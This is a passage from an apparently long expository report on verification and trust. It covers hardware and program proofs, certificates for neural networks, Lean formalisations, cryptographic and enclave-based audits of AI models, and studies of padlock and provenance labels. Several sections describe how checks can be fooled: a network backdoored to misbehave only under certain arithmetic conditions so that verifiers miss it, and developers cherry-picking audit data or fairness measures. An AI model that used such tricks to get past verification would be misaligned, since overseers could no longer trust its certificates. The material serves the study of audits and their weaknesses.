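Nobody had found a fault in the chips. The two sides disagreed about whether RSRE's checks amounted to a proof, which they could have done even if they agreed about every check. In *Proof and the computer* (1996), MacKenzie distinguishes formal proof, the logician's standard, from the rigorous argument that mathematicians normally accept. Most published mathematics would fail the stricter standard, so a defender of VIPER could say that Brock and Hunt had asked too much. But Cohn stated that RSRE's own designers had understood verification to mean a complete formal proof, which weakens that defence.

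Charter's case had problems too. The company had printed the claim of proof in its own brochure, though it may have relied on what the ministry's scientists told it. It would probably also have had to show that it lost sales because of the missing proof and not the chip's speed. A judge could have decided either point without defining proof. Still, experts disagreed about the product's main selling point. Charter had invested much of its capital in the product but could not assess that claim itself, and it ran out of money before anyone ruled on the dispute.

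The claims made for more recent hardware proofs are narrower. CHERIoT-Ibex is an open-source processor with built-in memory protection. Business Weekly's *lowRISC C.I.C. powers-up influential technology toolbox* describes a proof that, for any series of instructions, the processor performs the same memory operations as its formal specification. A buyer can see from that description that the proof covers memory operations but not, say, overheating. The work began as a third-year undergraduate project, according to the University of Oxford.

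### The argument over program proofs

The VIPER dispute came in the middle of a wider argument about proving software correct. In 1979 De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, predicted that such proofs would never be as important to software as proofs are to mathematics. (Richard De Millo later studied ballot-marking devices with Appel and Stark.)

They argued that a theorem earns mathematicians' trust by holding up as colleagues read the proof, discuss it, look for mistakes and use the result in their own work. Mathematicians rarely write out every logical step. A proof about a program is long and dull, they said, so nobody will read it or build on it, and it will never earn the same trust.

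Verification researchers could answer that a computer can check proofs that are too tedious for people. Cohn's work on the block model took several million elementary steps, which no colleague would ever read. She wanted verifiers to agree on a standard format so that a different program at another site could check them. This is a good way to check the inference, but somebody still has to read the specification.

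De Millo and colleagues also argued that real programs change constantly, and that even a small change can alter a program's behaviour so drastically that a proof about the previous version may be worthless. They added that the specifications of real programs are complicated, which makes it hard to know whether a specification is right. Automated checking has weakened the first point more than the second, since a computer can repeat a check after every change, although people may have to repair the proof first.

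The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied to the paper at the time in a *Letter to the Editor*. In a later note on that letter, he wrote that the paper had made excellent observations but drawn wrong conclusions. He thought it offered a false choice between sensible engineers who ignored verification and naive enthusiasts who expected far too much of it, though he admitted that there had been "quite a few" such enthusiasts.

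The philosopher James Fetzer made a different argument in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He thought De Millo and his co-authors were wrong to rely on social processes, because a valid proof is valid even if nobody reads it. His own premises were these:

1. A proof gives certainty only about abstract things, whose properties follow from definitions and axioms.
2. A program running on a computer is a physical process.
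3. Claims about physical processes depend on observation, which can make them probable but never certain.

Fetzer concluded that no proof can guarantee what a running program will do, even in theory.

Many verification researchers were angry, and some replied that they had never promised certainty about physical machines. If that is right, Fetzer's argument is sound but does not undermine their work. An engineer's calculations cannot guarantee that a bridge will stand either, but they are still worth doing. Cohn accepted much the same limit and concluded that anyone who calls a system verified should state which descriptions the proof compared, which behaviour it left out and what it assumed. She also described plans to extend proofs from software down to logic gates, which would leave less for people to take on trust.

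But the advertisements for VIPER did promise certainty or near-certainty. Fetzer may have been unfair to the researchers but right about what customers would think they were being promised.

### Certificates for neural networks

Researchers cannot usually write a complete specification for a neural network, since people train one precisely when they can't write down the rules. They can specify narrower properties, and the one they have studied most is robustness to small changes in the input. For a network that labels images, a certificate establishes that

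$$\text{if } |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel } i, \text{ then } \mathrm{label}(x') = \mathrm{label}(x),$$

where $x$ is one particular image, $x'$ is any altered version and $\varepsilon$ is the largest permitted change in a pixel's brightness.

Suppose a toy network takes two pixel values, $a$ and $b$, and computes $2a - b$. It labels the image a 3 if the result is positive and an 8 otherwise. For an image with $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.4$, the result is 0.8, so the label is 3. If each pixel may change by up to 0.1, the lowest possible result is $2 \times 0.5 - 0.5 = 0.5$. This is still positive, so no permitted change can alter the label, and a verifier can certify it without trying every altered image. If each pixel may change by up to 0.3, the lowest result is $2 \times 0.3 - 0.7 = -0.1$, so the label can change and the verifier cannot certify it. Real verifiers compute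 such bounds through many layers, and often have to use estimates so cautious that they cannot certify networks that are in fact robust.

The certificate doesn't establish that the label is right. If the image was really an 8, the certificate guarantees that the network will keep mislabeling it when the brightness changes slightly. The certificate also covers only images close to the one tested, which may exclude a tilted photograph of the same digit.

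The toy calculation used exact numbers, but computers round. On a calculator that keeps three digits, 1,000 + 1 comes to 1,000, and subtracting 1,000 leaves 0. Subtracting 1,000 first and then adding 1 gives 1. The order in which a computer adds numbers can therefore change a network's output, and that order depends on the processor, the software and how many images the computer handles at once.

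Neural network verifiers commonly guarantee soundness, which means that a property always holds when the verifier certifies it. The methods examined in *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) are sound for an idealised network with exact numbers, but the paper proves that they are not necessarily sound for the same network on a real computer.

To test this in practice, the researchers modified a network that reads handwritten digits so that it would misbehave only under certain computing conditions. Normally it labelled 98.11 per cent of test images correctly. When the hidden behaviour was active, this fell to 0.11 per cent. They then gave different versions to eight verifiers in ten configurations, using 100 images:

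| What set off the hidden behaviour | Where it appeared in tests | Verifier configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| The precision of the computer's numbers | One of two precisions | 10 of 10 |
| The order of addition, easiest version | 5 of 8 computing set-ups | 0 of 10 |
| The order of addition, harder version | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| The order of addition, hardest version | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

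Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes on the harder version to luck, because they proved that these verifiers are not guaranteed to catch it.

Researchers had found related weaknesses in 2021. Zombori and colleagues exploited rounding errors inside some verifiers, and Jia and Rinard exploited differences in precision between the verifier and the network. Verifiers that avoided the optimisation software responsible for the rounding errors could resist the first attack. The 2025 result is more serious because careful arithmetic inside the verifier does not help if the verifier analyses the idealised network.

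The researchers planted the behaviour themselves, in one small network, and the hardest version did not misbehave on any of the eight set-ups they tried. The experiment therefore does not show that certificates for honestly built networks often fail. Anyone who tested the network where it was going to run would also notice an accuracy of 0.11 per cent, but a dishonest developer could hide something subtler. That possibility matters for accountability because the certificate may be meant to keep the developer honest.

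One remedy is to certify a network together with a specific processor, software version and way of grouping inputs. If the order of addition is fixed and the verifier follows the same order, precision and rounding, its limits hold for the deployed network too. Szász and colleagues do not offer a working tool for this. Such a certificate would also expire whenever the operator changed the hardware, and somebody would have to check that the operator had not done so. (Cryptographic proofs that a company ran a particular model concern a different claim.)

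### The classification of finite simple groups

Computer-checked proof has been more successful in mathematics. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry, much as the primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. Its original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by roughly 100 mathematicians.

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math completed a version in Lean. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of code. The work exposed many errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy.

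The most substantial problem was in the 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification of finite simple groups. Axiom found counterexamples to an assertion the proof relied on, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. The theorem is true, and Axiom supplied a different proof.

The flaw lasted 40 years, which is good evidence against relying only on the social process that De Millo and his co-authors described. That process still deserves some credit, because the theorem mathematicians had believed was true. Verification also made the error easy to settle, since a specialist can check a counterexample directly, without trusting Axiom or reading 43 million lines. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues have put the code for *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* online with a map of the proof.

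People still need to check the specification. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, gives an example from Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so stating the theorem for "natural numbers" makes it false, because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean will accept the false version as a well-formed statement, but a working checker will never accept a proof of it.

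The formal statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. In November, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the 26 sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the classification's list. He considered the proof the strongest evidence that the statement was right. If someone had defined one of the groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the statement would be false and no proof could exist. The danger is a definition so loose that it makes the statement easy to prove, like the council's rule about dates.

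Checking the inference can also take more computing power than a reviewer has. When Anthropic asked the same author to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory on the 13 million lines. He refused to vouch for the proof until he had run it, and he completed the check after Anthropic, whose claim he was checking, lent him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

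Readers can also misunderstand what a check covers. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 290 results came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of those results does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" could easily assume so.

Even when the statement is right, the checked proof may differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, report such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, found that some intermediate results in Anthropic's proof also differ from those in the papers they follow, but none of the differences he investigated revealed a mathematical error. Such differences hardly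 matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but they matter more to a student who takes the check as a guarantee of the written explanation.

### Why "safe" and "fair" are harder to certify

Axiom had two advantages that someone certifying an AI system would lack. The theorem was about groups rather than a machine, so no hardware could violate it. Mathematicians had also agreed on what the theorem should state long before anyone tried to check it by computer. When they disagree about a definition, they can usually compare it with known examples.

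People disagree about how to specify fairness. Suppose a bank receives 100 loan applications from each of two groups, and 60 people in the first group and 30 in the second would repay. A program that predicts repayment perfectly approves exactly those people. It meets a specification that requires equal error rates, because it makes no errors, but it fails one that requires equal approval rates.

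The bank could approve 45 people from each group instead. It would then refuse at least 15 people in the first group who would have repaid, and lend to at least 15 in the second who would not repay. A formal proof could show that either program meets its specification. A refused applicant could accept that proof and still object to the definition of fairness, which the bank probably chose without asking her.

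Safety is even harder to specify, because it depends on how people use a system and on circumstances its designers did not foresee. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity when translating written mathematics into formal language. A phrase such as "does not cause harm" is far vaguer than most mathematics, and anyone who translates it will have to make choices that others may reject.

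Developers can still prove narrower properties, some of which would be valuable. For example, they could prove that the software around an AI agent never sends a payment above £500 without a record of human approval. An investigator could then rule out one explanation for a missing £10,000, provided that the bank was running the version of the software that the proof covers. She would still have to find out whether the person who clicked "approve" had read the request.

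## Cryptographic and hardware-attested audits of AI systems

Outsiders usually cannot check which model an AI company runs, because the company keeps it secret. Two techniques let a company prove specific claims about a model without handing it over. The company can publish a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs, or it can run a test inside attested hardware, where a chip signs the result.

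There is much that such techniques could improve. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule examined 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 24 evaluation reports and the documents developers published with 68 models. Only 38.1 per cent of the claims, and 26.3 per cent of the safety claims, had good support.

### Proving a result about a secret model

The company first publishes a commitment to its model, which is a short code computed from a random number and the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The code reveals nothing about the model, but the company cannot later find a different model that matches it.

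Someone then has to write the claim as an exact calculation, such as "the committed model answers at least 90 per cent of these questions correctly". In many systems, software turns the steps of that calculation into equations between polynomials. If the company cheats at any step, the two sides of some equation are different polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points, so a checker who tests one point chosen at random from $10^{18}$ has at most a one-in-a-trillion chance of missing the cheating. The company also masks the model's values with random numbers, so the checker learns only that the equations hold.

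An audit that uses such proofs requires trust in more than mathematics, although *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, describes the proofs as requiring no other trust. The software that writes the equations may have faults, and some proof systems depend on someone having generated the public keys honestly. The mathematics also doesn't establish where the data came from.

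### Testing a model inside attested hardware

The hardware approach uses an enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for AI agents, even the owner of the hardware cannot interfere with code running there.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype for a model developer and an auditor who do not trust each other. It works like this:

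1. The auditor and a regulator agree on a test, which consists of code and data.
2. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates a fresh pair of keys. The hardware signs a statement containing the public key and a fingerprint of the image.
3. The developer and the auditor check this statement against the hardware vendor's public key. They then encrypt the model and the test so that only the enclave can read them.
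4. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result. A signed statement ties the result to fingerprints of the model, the code and the data, and goes into a public log.
5. When a customer uses the model later, another enclave loads it and stops if the fingerprint does not match. Otherwise it signs each answer together with the customer's prompt and the audit result.

The customer can keep the signed answers and show them to a regulator if the audit missed something. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest that after an accident, the operator of a self-driving car could prove in court that the car was running the audited model.

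Everyone has to trust the hardware vendor, which for the prototype was Amazon's cloud business. The public also has to trust the auditor's choice of test, because the auditor shows the code and data only to the regulator, which makes it harder for the developer to cheat. As *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* points out, if an agency's scoring criteria favour one style of grant proposal, the hardware will still attest that every applicant faced the same flawed criteria.

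Another weakness of the prototype is that the researchers tested a compressed version of the model, because the enclave had too little memory for the full one. Their design allows a developer to deploy the full model and cite the compressed model's result as an approximation. On a test of general knowledge, the compressed model scored 51.4 per cent and the full one 58.9, though part of the gap came from other differences in the set-up. Their rates of toxic output were closer, at 2.4 and 2.6 per cent. The signed records disclose the compression, but a customer who sees only the word "audited" would not know that the auditor had tested a different model.

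### A lender proves that its model is fair

Suppose a lender has 1,000 past loan applications, 500 from each of two groups, A and B. It publishes commitments to its model and to the applications. It then publishes a zero-knowledge proof that, on those applications, the model's approval rates for the two groups differ by no more than five percentage points:

$$|P(\text{approve} \mid A) - P(\text{approve} \mid B)| \le 0.05.$$

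The model approves 300 people in group A (60 per cent) and 290 in group B (58 per cent), so the proof is valid. Anyone can check it without seeing the model or the applications. If the gap had been 20 points, the lender could not have produced a valid proof.

But the lender chose the applications. Suppose it had another 1,000 on file, again 500 from each group, and the model would approve 300 from group A and 150 from group B. Across all 2,000 applications, the approval rates are 60 per cent for group A and 44 per cent for group B. If the lender leaves out the second 1,000, nobody who checks the proof can tell, because the proof hides the data.

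The lender also chose the measure. The model could assess group A carefully but pick 58 per cent of group B by lottery. If 250 of the 500 people in group B would repay, the lottery would approve about 145 of them, or 58 per cent. A careful assessment might approve 90 per cent of the people in group A who would repay. Another common measure, equal opportunity, compares these two rates. The model would pass the lender's test but badly fail equal opportunity, whereas a model that rejected everybody would pass both.

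The lender claims to lend fairly, but its proof only establishes an inequality about 1,000 applications. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a paper on checking research done with AI, makes the same distinction, between a claim and an artefact, and points out that no tool checks whether the two match.

The lender could also prove that the committed model is fair and then use another to decide applications. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), who present *FairZK*, a system for proving fairness, note that an applicant who has the commitment could receive a second proof that the committed model made her decision. But their work concentrates on the fairness proof, and the second proof requires a separate computation for every applicant. Even with that proof, a loan officer might have overruled the model.

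### What a rejected applicant can do with the proof

The lender turns down a woman from group B and refers her to its proof. She runs the checking software, which accepts the proof. She now knows that the model treated the two groups similarly on 1,000 old applications, but not why the lender rejected her. The model turned down 210 people from group B in that dataset, and the proof is valid no matter how many of them deserved to be rejected.

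If a loan applicant sues for discrimination, the lender will probably present its cryptographic proof of fairness as a defence. She would then need an expert to explain why a proof that is valid for these applications and this measure does not settle whether the lender discriminated. Without the proof, the lender would have had to rely on evidence she could question more easily, such as a manager's testimony. The proof could therefore make the case more costly for her, though a court that understood its limits could avoid this by asking the lender to justify its choices first.

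A proof about the decision in her own case would help her much more. To check it, she would need the inputs the lender gave the model. If these included an income of £18,000 and she earns £28,000, she could show the mistake with a payslip, without an expert.

Such a proof is also more reliable than asking the lender to rerun her application a year later. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026), which included experiments on real credit applications, found that a model can give perfectly stable results now and still fail to reproduce past decisions at the boundaries of a policy. Rerunning the model would therefore be least reliable for applicants who narrowly missed the cut-off, who would also be the most likely to need the original decision.

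The commitment may be the most valuable thing the lender has given her. If a court lets her expert inspect the model, the lender cannot secretly substitute a better one, because it would not match the published commitment. But she needs a court order first, and judges in England have often refused to order disclosure when computer evidence was in dispute.

### The assumptions behind the schemes

In *Don't Trust the Process*, which appeared at the FAccT conference in June 2026, Paris, AJung Moon and Jin Guo argue that problems like the lender's are systematic. They say that researchers have to turn a messy governance problem into a computation before they can verify anything cryptographically or statistically, and that they do this using shared assumptions they have not examined. Paris and her colleagues conclude that existing approaches rely on fallacies, which leave loopholes for dishonest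 developers and lead people to trust the process too much. They want researchers to develop non-technical forms of verification as well. Paris works in the field herself and is writing her doctorate on AI verifiability, with a particular interest in cryptographic methods.

Published schemes make several assumptions that a dishonest developer could exploit. One is that a model that does well in the audit will do well afterwards. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that many schemes based on zero-knowledge proofs do not guarantee this. They produced a model that was certified as more than 99 per cent accurate on the audit data but was less than 30 per cent accurate on new data of the same kind.

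This is strong evidence for Paris and colleagues' argument, because a useless model had a valid certificate. However, Luck and colleagues then defined stricter security requirements and proved that a new protocol meets them. Cryptographers can apparently close this loophole themselves once they notice it.

FairZK tries a different solution, which is to avoid testing on a particular dataset. Its proof uses the secret model and two statistics for each input, for example from a census. One, $\delta_i$, is the difference between the two groups' averages. The other, $\Delta_i$, is the furthest that anyone is from their own group's average. For logistic regression, a simple kind of model that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1, the gap between the groups' average scores is at most

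$$\frac{1}{4}\Big|\sum_i w_i\delta_i\Big| + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |w_i|\Delta_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on input $i$.

Suppose the only input is income, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a weight of 2. The groups' averages differ by 0.1, and nobody is more than 0.3 from their group's average. The formula gives 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35, so the lender can prove that the gap is no more than 35 percentage points. If one group's incomes are simply the other's shifted down by 0.1, the true gap cannot exceed 5 percentage points. A fair model can therefore get a weak certificate, but Zhang and colleagues report that their bounds closely track the measured fairness of models, which makes the bounds useful for comparing models.

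Removing the dataset also makes the guarantee depend on different assumptions about applicants. The people who apply to a particular lender may differ a lot from the census population, and the guarantee does not cover an applicant whose income is outside the assumed range.

More seriously, the formula limits the gap in average scores, which Zhang and colleagues equate with the gap in approval rates. The two gaps are the same if each applicant's score is their chance of approval. But a lender may instead approve everyone above a cut-off. If everyone in group A scores 0.51, everyone in group B scores 0.49 and the cut-off is 0.50, the average scores differ by only 0.02, but the lender approves all of group A and none of group B. Better cryptography would not help, because someone who knows how the lender uses the scores has to notice the problem.

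A developer also decides which results to publish. Suppose a lender's unfair model has a 10 per cent chance of passing on any one combination of dataset and fairness measure, and the lender privately tries 20 independent combinations. The chance that the model passes on at least one is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88 per cent. The lender can then publish a valid proof of a passing result, and that proof will not reveal the other attempts.

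Some designs protect against this. In *Attestable Audits*, an auditor provides the test, and in one version of FairZK, a third party supplies the statistics from a secret dataset, so the lender cannot tune its model to them. A lender that must commit to its model before an independent auditor chooses the test has little opportunity to cheat. But this protection comes from the division of roles, which the regulator must enforce, since a lender that sets its own test can use the same cryptography.

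Paris and colleagues are therefore right that dishonest developers can exploit these methods, though not all of the loopholes are inherent to the methods. But attacks on the schemes are not enough to establish the researchers' further conclusion about misplaced trust.

### What the methods offer and what they cost

Supporters of these methods can reply that the usual alternative is taking a company's word. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) points out that customers of a closed model have to take its benchmark results at face value, because repeating the tests is costly or impossible. *Accountable Algorithms* (Joshua Kroll and colleagues, 2017) made a broader case, proposing that institutions use commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to show that they fixed their rules in advance and applied them consistently, even if they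 had good reasons to keep the rules secret.

Showing that a lender used the same model for everyone is a modest but valuable aim. It lets an applicant rule out that someone invented a special rule for her, though she can still object to the rule itself.

Schnabl and colleagues also argue on practical grounds that attested audits would catch honest mistakes, such as mixing up two results or deploying the wrong version of a model, and would shift the cost of testing from regulators, who have little money, to developers. This resembles the case for making an employer explain its electronic signature system, since the developer can spread the cost over all its customers.

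The costs vary enormously with what the developer wants to prove:

| Method | What it covered | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof (FairZK) | Fairness bound for a network with 47 million parameters | 343 seconds |
| Zero-knowledge proof (zkLLM) | One run of a language model with 13 billion parameters | 15 minutes, using graphics chips |
| Zero-knowledge proof (a 2025 preprint) | One token from a language model with 8 billion parameters | 150 seconds on one processor core |
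| Enclave (*Attestable Audits*) | 100,000 tokens from a compressed model with 8 billion parameters | $5.80, compared with $0.12 for the full model on an ordinary graphics chip |

Zhang and colleagues report the first two figures. The third comes from noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, which warns that the preprint does not describe its experimental set-up. At that rate, proving a 200-token answer would take more than eight hours, so proving every answer from a large chatbot is not yet practical. Proving that a lender's model is fair is already practical, because such a model is usually far smaller than a language model.

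Schnabl and colleagues' headline figure of 21.7 times compares an ordinary processor with a graphics chip. Their prices put the enclave at about 48 times the cost of the graphics chip, but a test that produces a million tokens would still cost only $58. Time is the bigger obstacle, because at 1.84 tokens per second the test would take more than six days in the enclave, compared with less than an hour and a half on the graphics chip. They expect that enclaves on graphics chips could reduce the overhead to about five times.

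Proof systems are also improving. In August 2026 the company Attestable announced $20 million in funding and said it had made proofs for language models practical. According to noze, the company's technical post lists two temporary limits, a maximum of 16,000 tokens and the rounding of some of the model's numbers to integers, and describes its measurements as early results from a single chip. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) say existing proofs require too much computation for large models and propose a lighter method. Governments increasingly use the amount of computing in a model's training to decide which rules apply, but they have to rely on what developers report. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang make the more ambitious argument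 that a proof could replace this self-reporting.

### When the hardware or the proof system fails

Published research has undermined some hardware attestations and some proof systems, including the six that OtterSec's *Unfaithful claims* reports breaking.

Schnabl and colleagues answer that the signed statement identifies the enclave's software, so people can stop accepting a version once somebody finds it vulnerable. This protects future audits, but earlier results that relied on the vulnerable version become doubtful. They also suggest repeating the audit on hardware from several vendors, so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. But every additional enclave holds another copy of the secret model. If two vendors' enclaves each have an independent 5 per cent chance of being broken, there is a 0.25 per cent chance that both are broken, but an almost 10 per cent chance that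 at least one is broken and could leak the model.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the AI risk research institute MIRI, describes a design with defences beyond signing keys and tamper-evident seals. The design separates the fast chips that do most of the computing from very simple ones that handle security, and records network traffic so that inspectors can examine it elsewhere. Each side can secure its own simple devices, so rival governments would not need to agree on a chip that both trust. MIRI mentions zero-knowledge proofs as a possible second option if they mature.

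Caution about commercial hardware makes sense for international agreements. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* warns that a state with detailed knowledge of a processor's design might forge attestations that an ordinary attacker could not. A small lender is unlikely to be able to do this, so commercial hardware may be good enough for its audit.

### Auditors with direct access

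A human auditor in the lender's office could find the missing applications much more easily, because a proof addresses only the question someone chose beforehand. She can see that there are 2,000 files while the proof covers 1,000, and ask about the rest. She can also question staff, discover the cut-off, and design a new test when an answer makes her suspicious.

The auditor's evidence has its own weakness, because outsiders must take her word for it, and the lender may have selected her and be paying her. Once she leaves, nothing stops the lender from changing the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving each finding a validity period and reconsidering it when the system changes. A zero-knowledge proof needs a validity period too, because the lender's proof will still pass the check in 2036, long after its applicants and model have changed.

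The same work defines "treaty-grade" verification as assurance strong enough to rely on even if the audited party uses every opportunity to deceive. Neither the auditor nor the lender's proof reaches that standard alone, but together they could provide stronger assurance. The auditor could choose the applications from the complete file, and the commitment would then let customers check that the lender had kept using the model she examined.

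The value of a direct audit depends heavily on what the auditor may inspect, whether she can publish unwelcome findings, and who can make the company act on them. Cryptography could help outsiders confirm that a company deployed the model its auditor saw, but it can't give anyone the power to inspect, publish, or enforce.

### Reasons and a way to object

None of this audit work is designed specifically for the rejected applicant. Rane and others who write about due process start from her need to know the reasons for a decision and to contest it. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* proposes measuring accountability by who can act, contest a decision, obtain an explanation and compel a correction. By that measure, the lender's fairness proof gives her almost nothing, though it may be useful to a regulator.

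Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, reach a similar conclusion without requiring anyone to understand the model's inner workings. They argue that nobody knows exactly what happens in a surgeon's brain either, but hospitals can check a surgeon's results and patients can sue. They consider formal checks, including cryptographic ones, decisive only within the formal system someone has specified.

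For decisions in areas such as credit or employment, Konrad and colleagues set six requirements: a defined area of use, independent checks, monitoring, a named responsible party, a way to contest decisions, and a procedure for withdrawing the system. Each scores 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not, and the overall score is the lowest of the six. A lender that met every requirement except the way to contest decisions would average 83 per cent but score 0 overall, so it could not use the model.

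This rule is strict and could block a model that treats applicants better than the loan officers it would replace. But averaging would let a lender make up for a missing appeal process with a more elaborate proof, which would be worse for applicants the lender wrongly rejects.

The lender can keep its model secret and still give reasons. Konrad and colleagues point to the notices that explain why a lender refused credit, and to explanations of what would have changed the outcome. The lender could tell the applicant, for instance, that it would have approved her with an income of £24,000. A zero-knowledge proof could then confirm that the committed model approves an otherwise identical application at that income. She would have a reason she could understand and evidence that the lender had not made it up. If she does earn £28,000, she has grounds for an appeal, provided that someone at the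 lender has the authority to reverse the decision.

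## Experiments on how people read verification marks

Attacks on audit schemes show that a valid certificate can mislead, but finding out whether people are misled in practice requires studying them. Researchers have studied one verification mark, the browser padlock, since at least 2002, and their findings help explain why Google eventually removed it from Chrome's address bar.

### The browser padlock

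The browser padlock meant that the connection to the website was encrypted, so nobody in between could read or alter the data. It did not mean that the website's owner was honest, and a fraudulent shop with a padlock could still steal a shopper's card number.

In *It builds trust with the customers* (2022), Google researchers von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark showed 1,880 American Chrome users a picture of an unfamiliar online shop. The address bar had the padlock, a neutral settings icon or no icon, assigned at random. Participants rated how likely they were to continue with an order. They then saw Chrome's page information panel, which described the connection as secure, and rated this again.

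| Icon in the address bar | All participants who would continue | Those who had mentioned the padlock or its absence | The same group after seeing the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padlock | 74% | 89% | 94% |
| Settings icon | 53% | 21% | 78% |
| None | 50% | 17% | 78% |

A missing padlock had long been a sign of an unencrypted connection, so much of the caution was sensible. The fall from 74 to 50 per cent is therefore not necessarily evidence of false confidence.

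At the end of the survey, participants chose the padlock's meanings from a list. Seventy per cent chose a secure connection, but 74 per cent chose a secure website and 51 per cent thought it was safe to enter data. Just 11 per cent chose only a secure connection. Among people who had mentioned the padlock, 88 per cent of those who misunderstood it thought the shop seemed trustworthy, compared with 75 per cent of those who understood it. That 13-point gap is close to a direct measure of false confidence, though people who misread the padlock may also be more trusting in general.

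People may do even worse when they have to explain the padlock in their own words. In a separate survey of 528 web users, described by its researchers for the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, 63 per cent of those who answered believed they knew what the padlock meant, but only 7 per cent explained it correctly.

The Google researchers think the panel should be easy to find because it reassures people. But the panel also covered only the connection and the site's settings, not whether the shop would deliver the goods, so people may simply have drawn false confidence from its longer explanation instead.

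Von Zezschwitz and colleagues acknowledge that the survey's figures may not carry over to ordinary browsing, because people rarely assess a website unless asked to. They cite a 2007 study of simulated online banking in which every participant entered a password even when the padlock was missing. But they also cite an experiment in which more people clicked on fraudulent links or entered passwords on fraudulent sites when the signs of encryption were present.

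Google had redesigned Chrome's padlock icon in 2016 because users misunderstood it, but the change didn't help much. Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) announced that a settings icon would replace the padlock that September. By then nearly all phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, had the padlock too. More than 95 per cent of the pages that Chrome loaded on Windows used encryption, so Chrome could treat encryption as normal and warn people only when it was missing. That approach would not yet work for photographs, because most genuine ones are unsigned.

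### Provenance on a social media feed

*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the first experiments on how people read C2PA-style manifests. In the experiment, 595 people in the US and UK rated nine posts on an imitation Twitter feed, then rated the same posts with provenance information they could open. For each picture or video, participants rated their trust in it and agreement with a claim about it on five-point scales.

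When participants saw provenance information for deceptive pictures assembled from several sources, their agreement with the false claims fell by 0.82 points for one group of pictures and 0.92 for another. This is a worthwhile improvement, but every participant saw the posts without provenance first, so some of it may have come from seeing them a second time.

The results were worse when the provenance was imperfect. About half the participants saw some posts marked "incomplete", meaning someone had edited the file in software that did not update the manifest, or "invalid", meaning someone had tampered with the record. The others saw the same posts with an ordinary mark. For one accurate news picture, the "invalid" mark reduced agreement with the true claim by 1.16 points more than the ordinary mark did. For another, the "incomplete" mark reduced it by 0.43 points more.

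Some doubt is reasonable when a record has been tampered with, but it is harder to justify when the record is incomplete, since an honest picture editor with old software could leave gaps in it. Feng and colleagues conclude that participants confused the credibility of the provenance record with the credibility of the picture.

In a much larger experiment, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026) tested labels showing intact provenance on 6,114 people in the US, the UK and Norway (*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*). Each person saw six news previews, with no provenance information or one of three levels of detail. The labels made the images seem more credible and increased trust in the news source.

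This is good news for publishers, but the experiment could not show whether readers judged pictures more accurately, because it included no AI-generated images for them to reject. The researchers also had to invent some of the provenance details and use placeholder text for the edits. Participants had no way to know this, which illustrates how a label can increase trust whether or not its contents are accurate.

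Publishers' own figures need similarly careful reading. The BBC has reported that 83 per cent of people in a trial trusted the media more after seeing its credentials. According to the BBC's *Does provenance build trust?*, that figure came from 1,200 people who chose to take part and answered three multiple-choice questions. The BBC's quantitative research found a mainly neutral effect on trust, with some signs of an increase.

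### AI labels and the truth of a claim

A label that identifies an image as AI-generated describes where the image came from. The claim beside the image may still be true, as when a newspaper illustrates a real court case with an AI image, and people can also use real photographs to illustrate lies.

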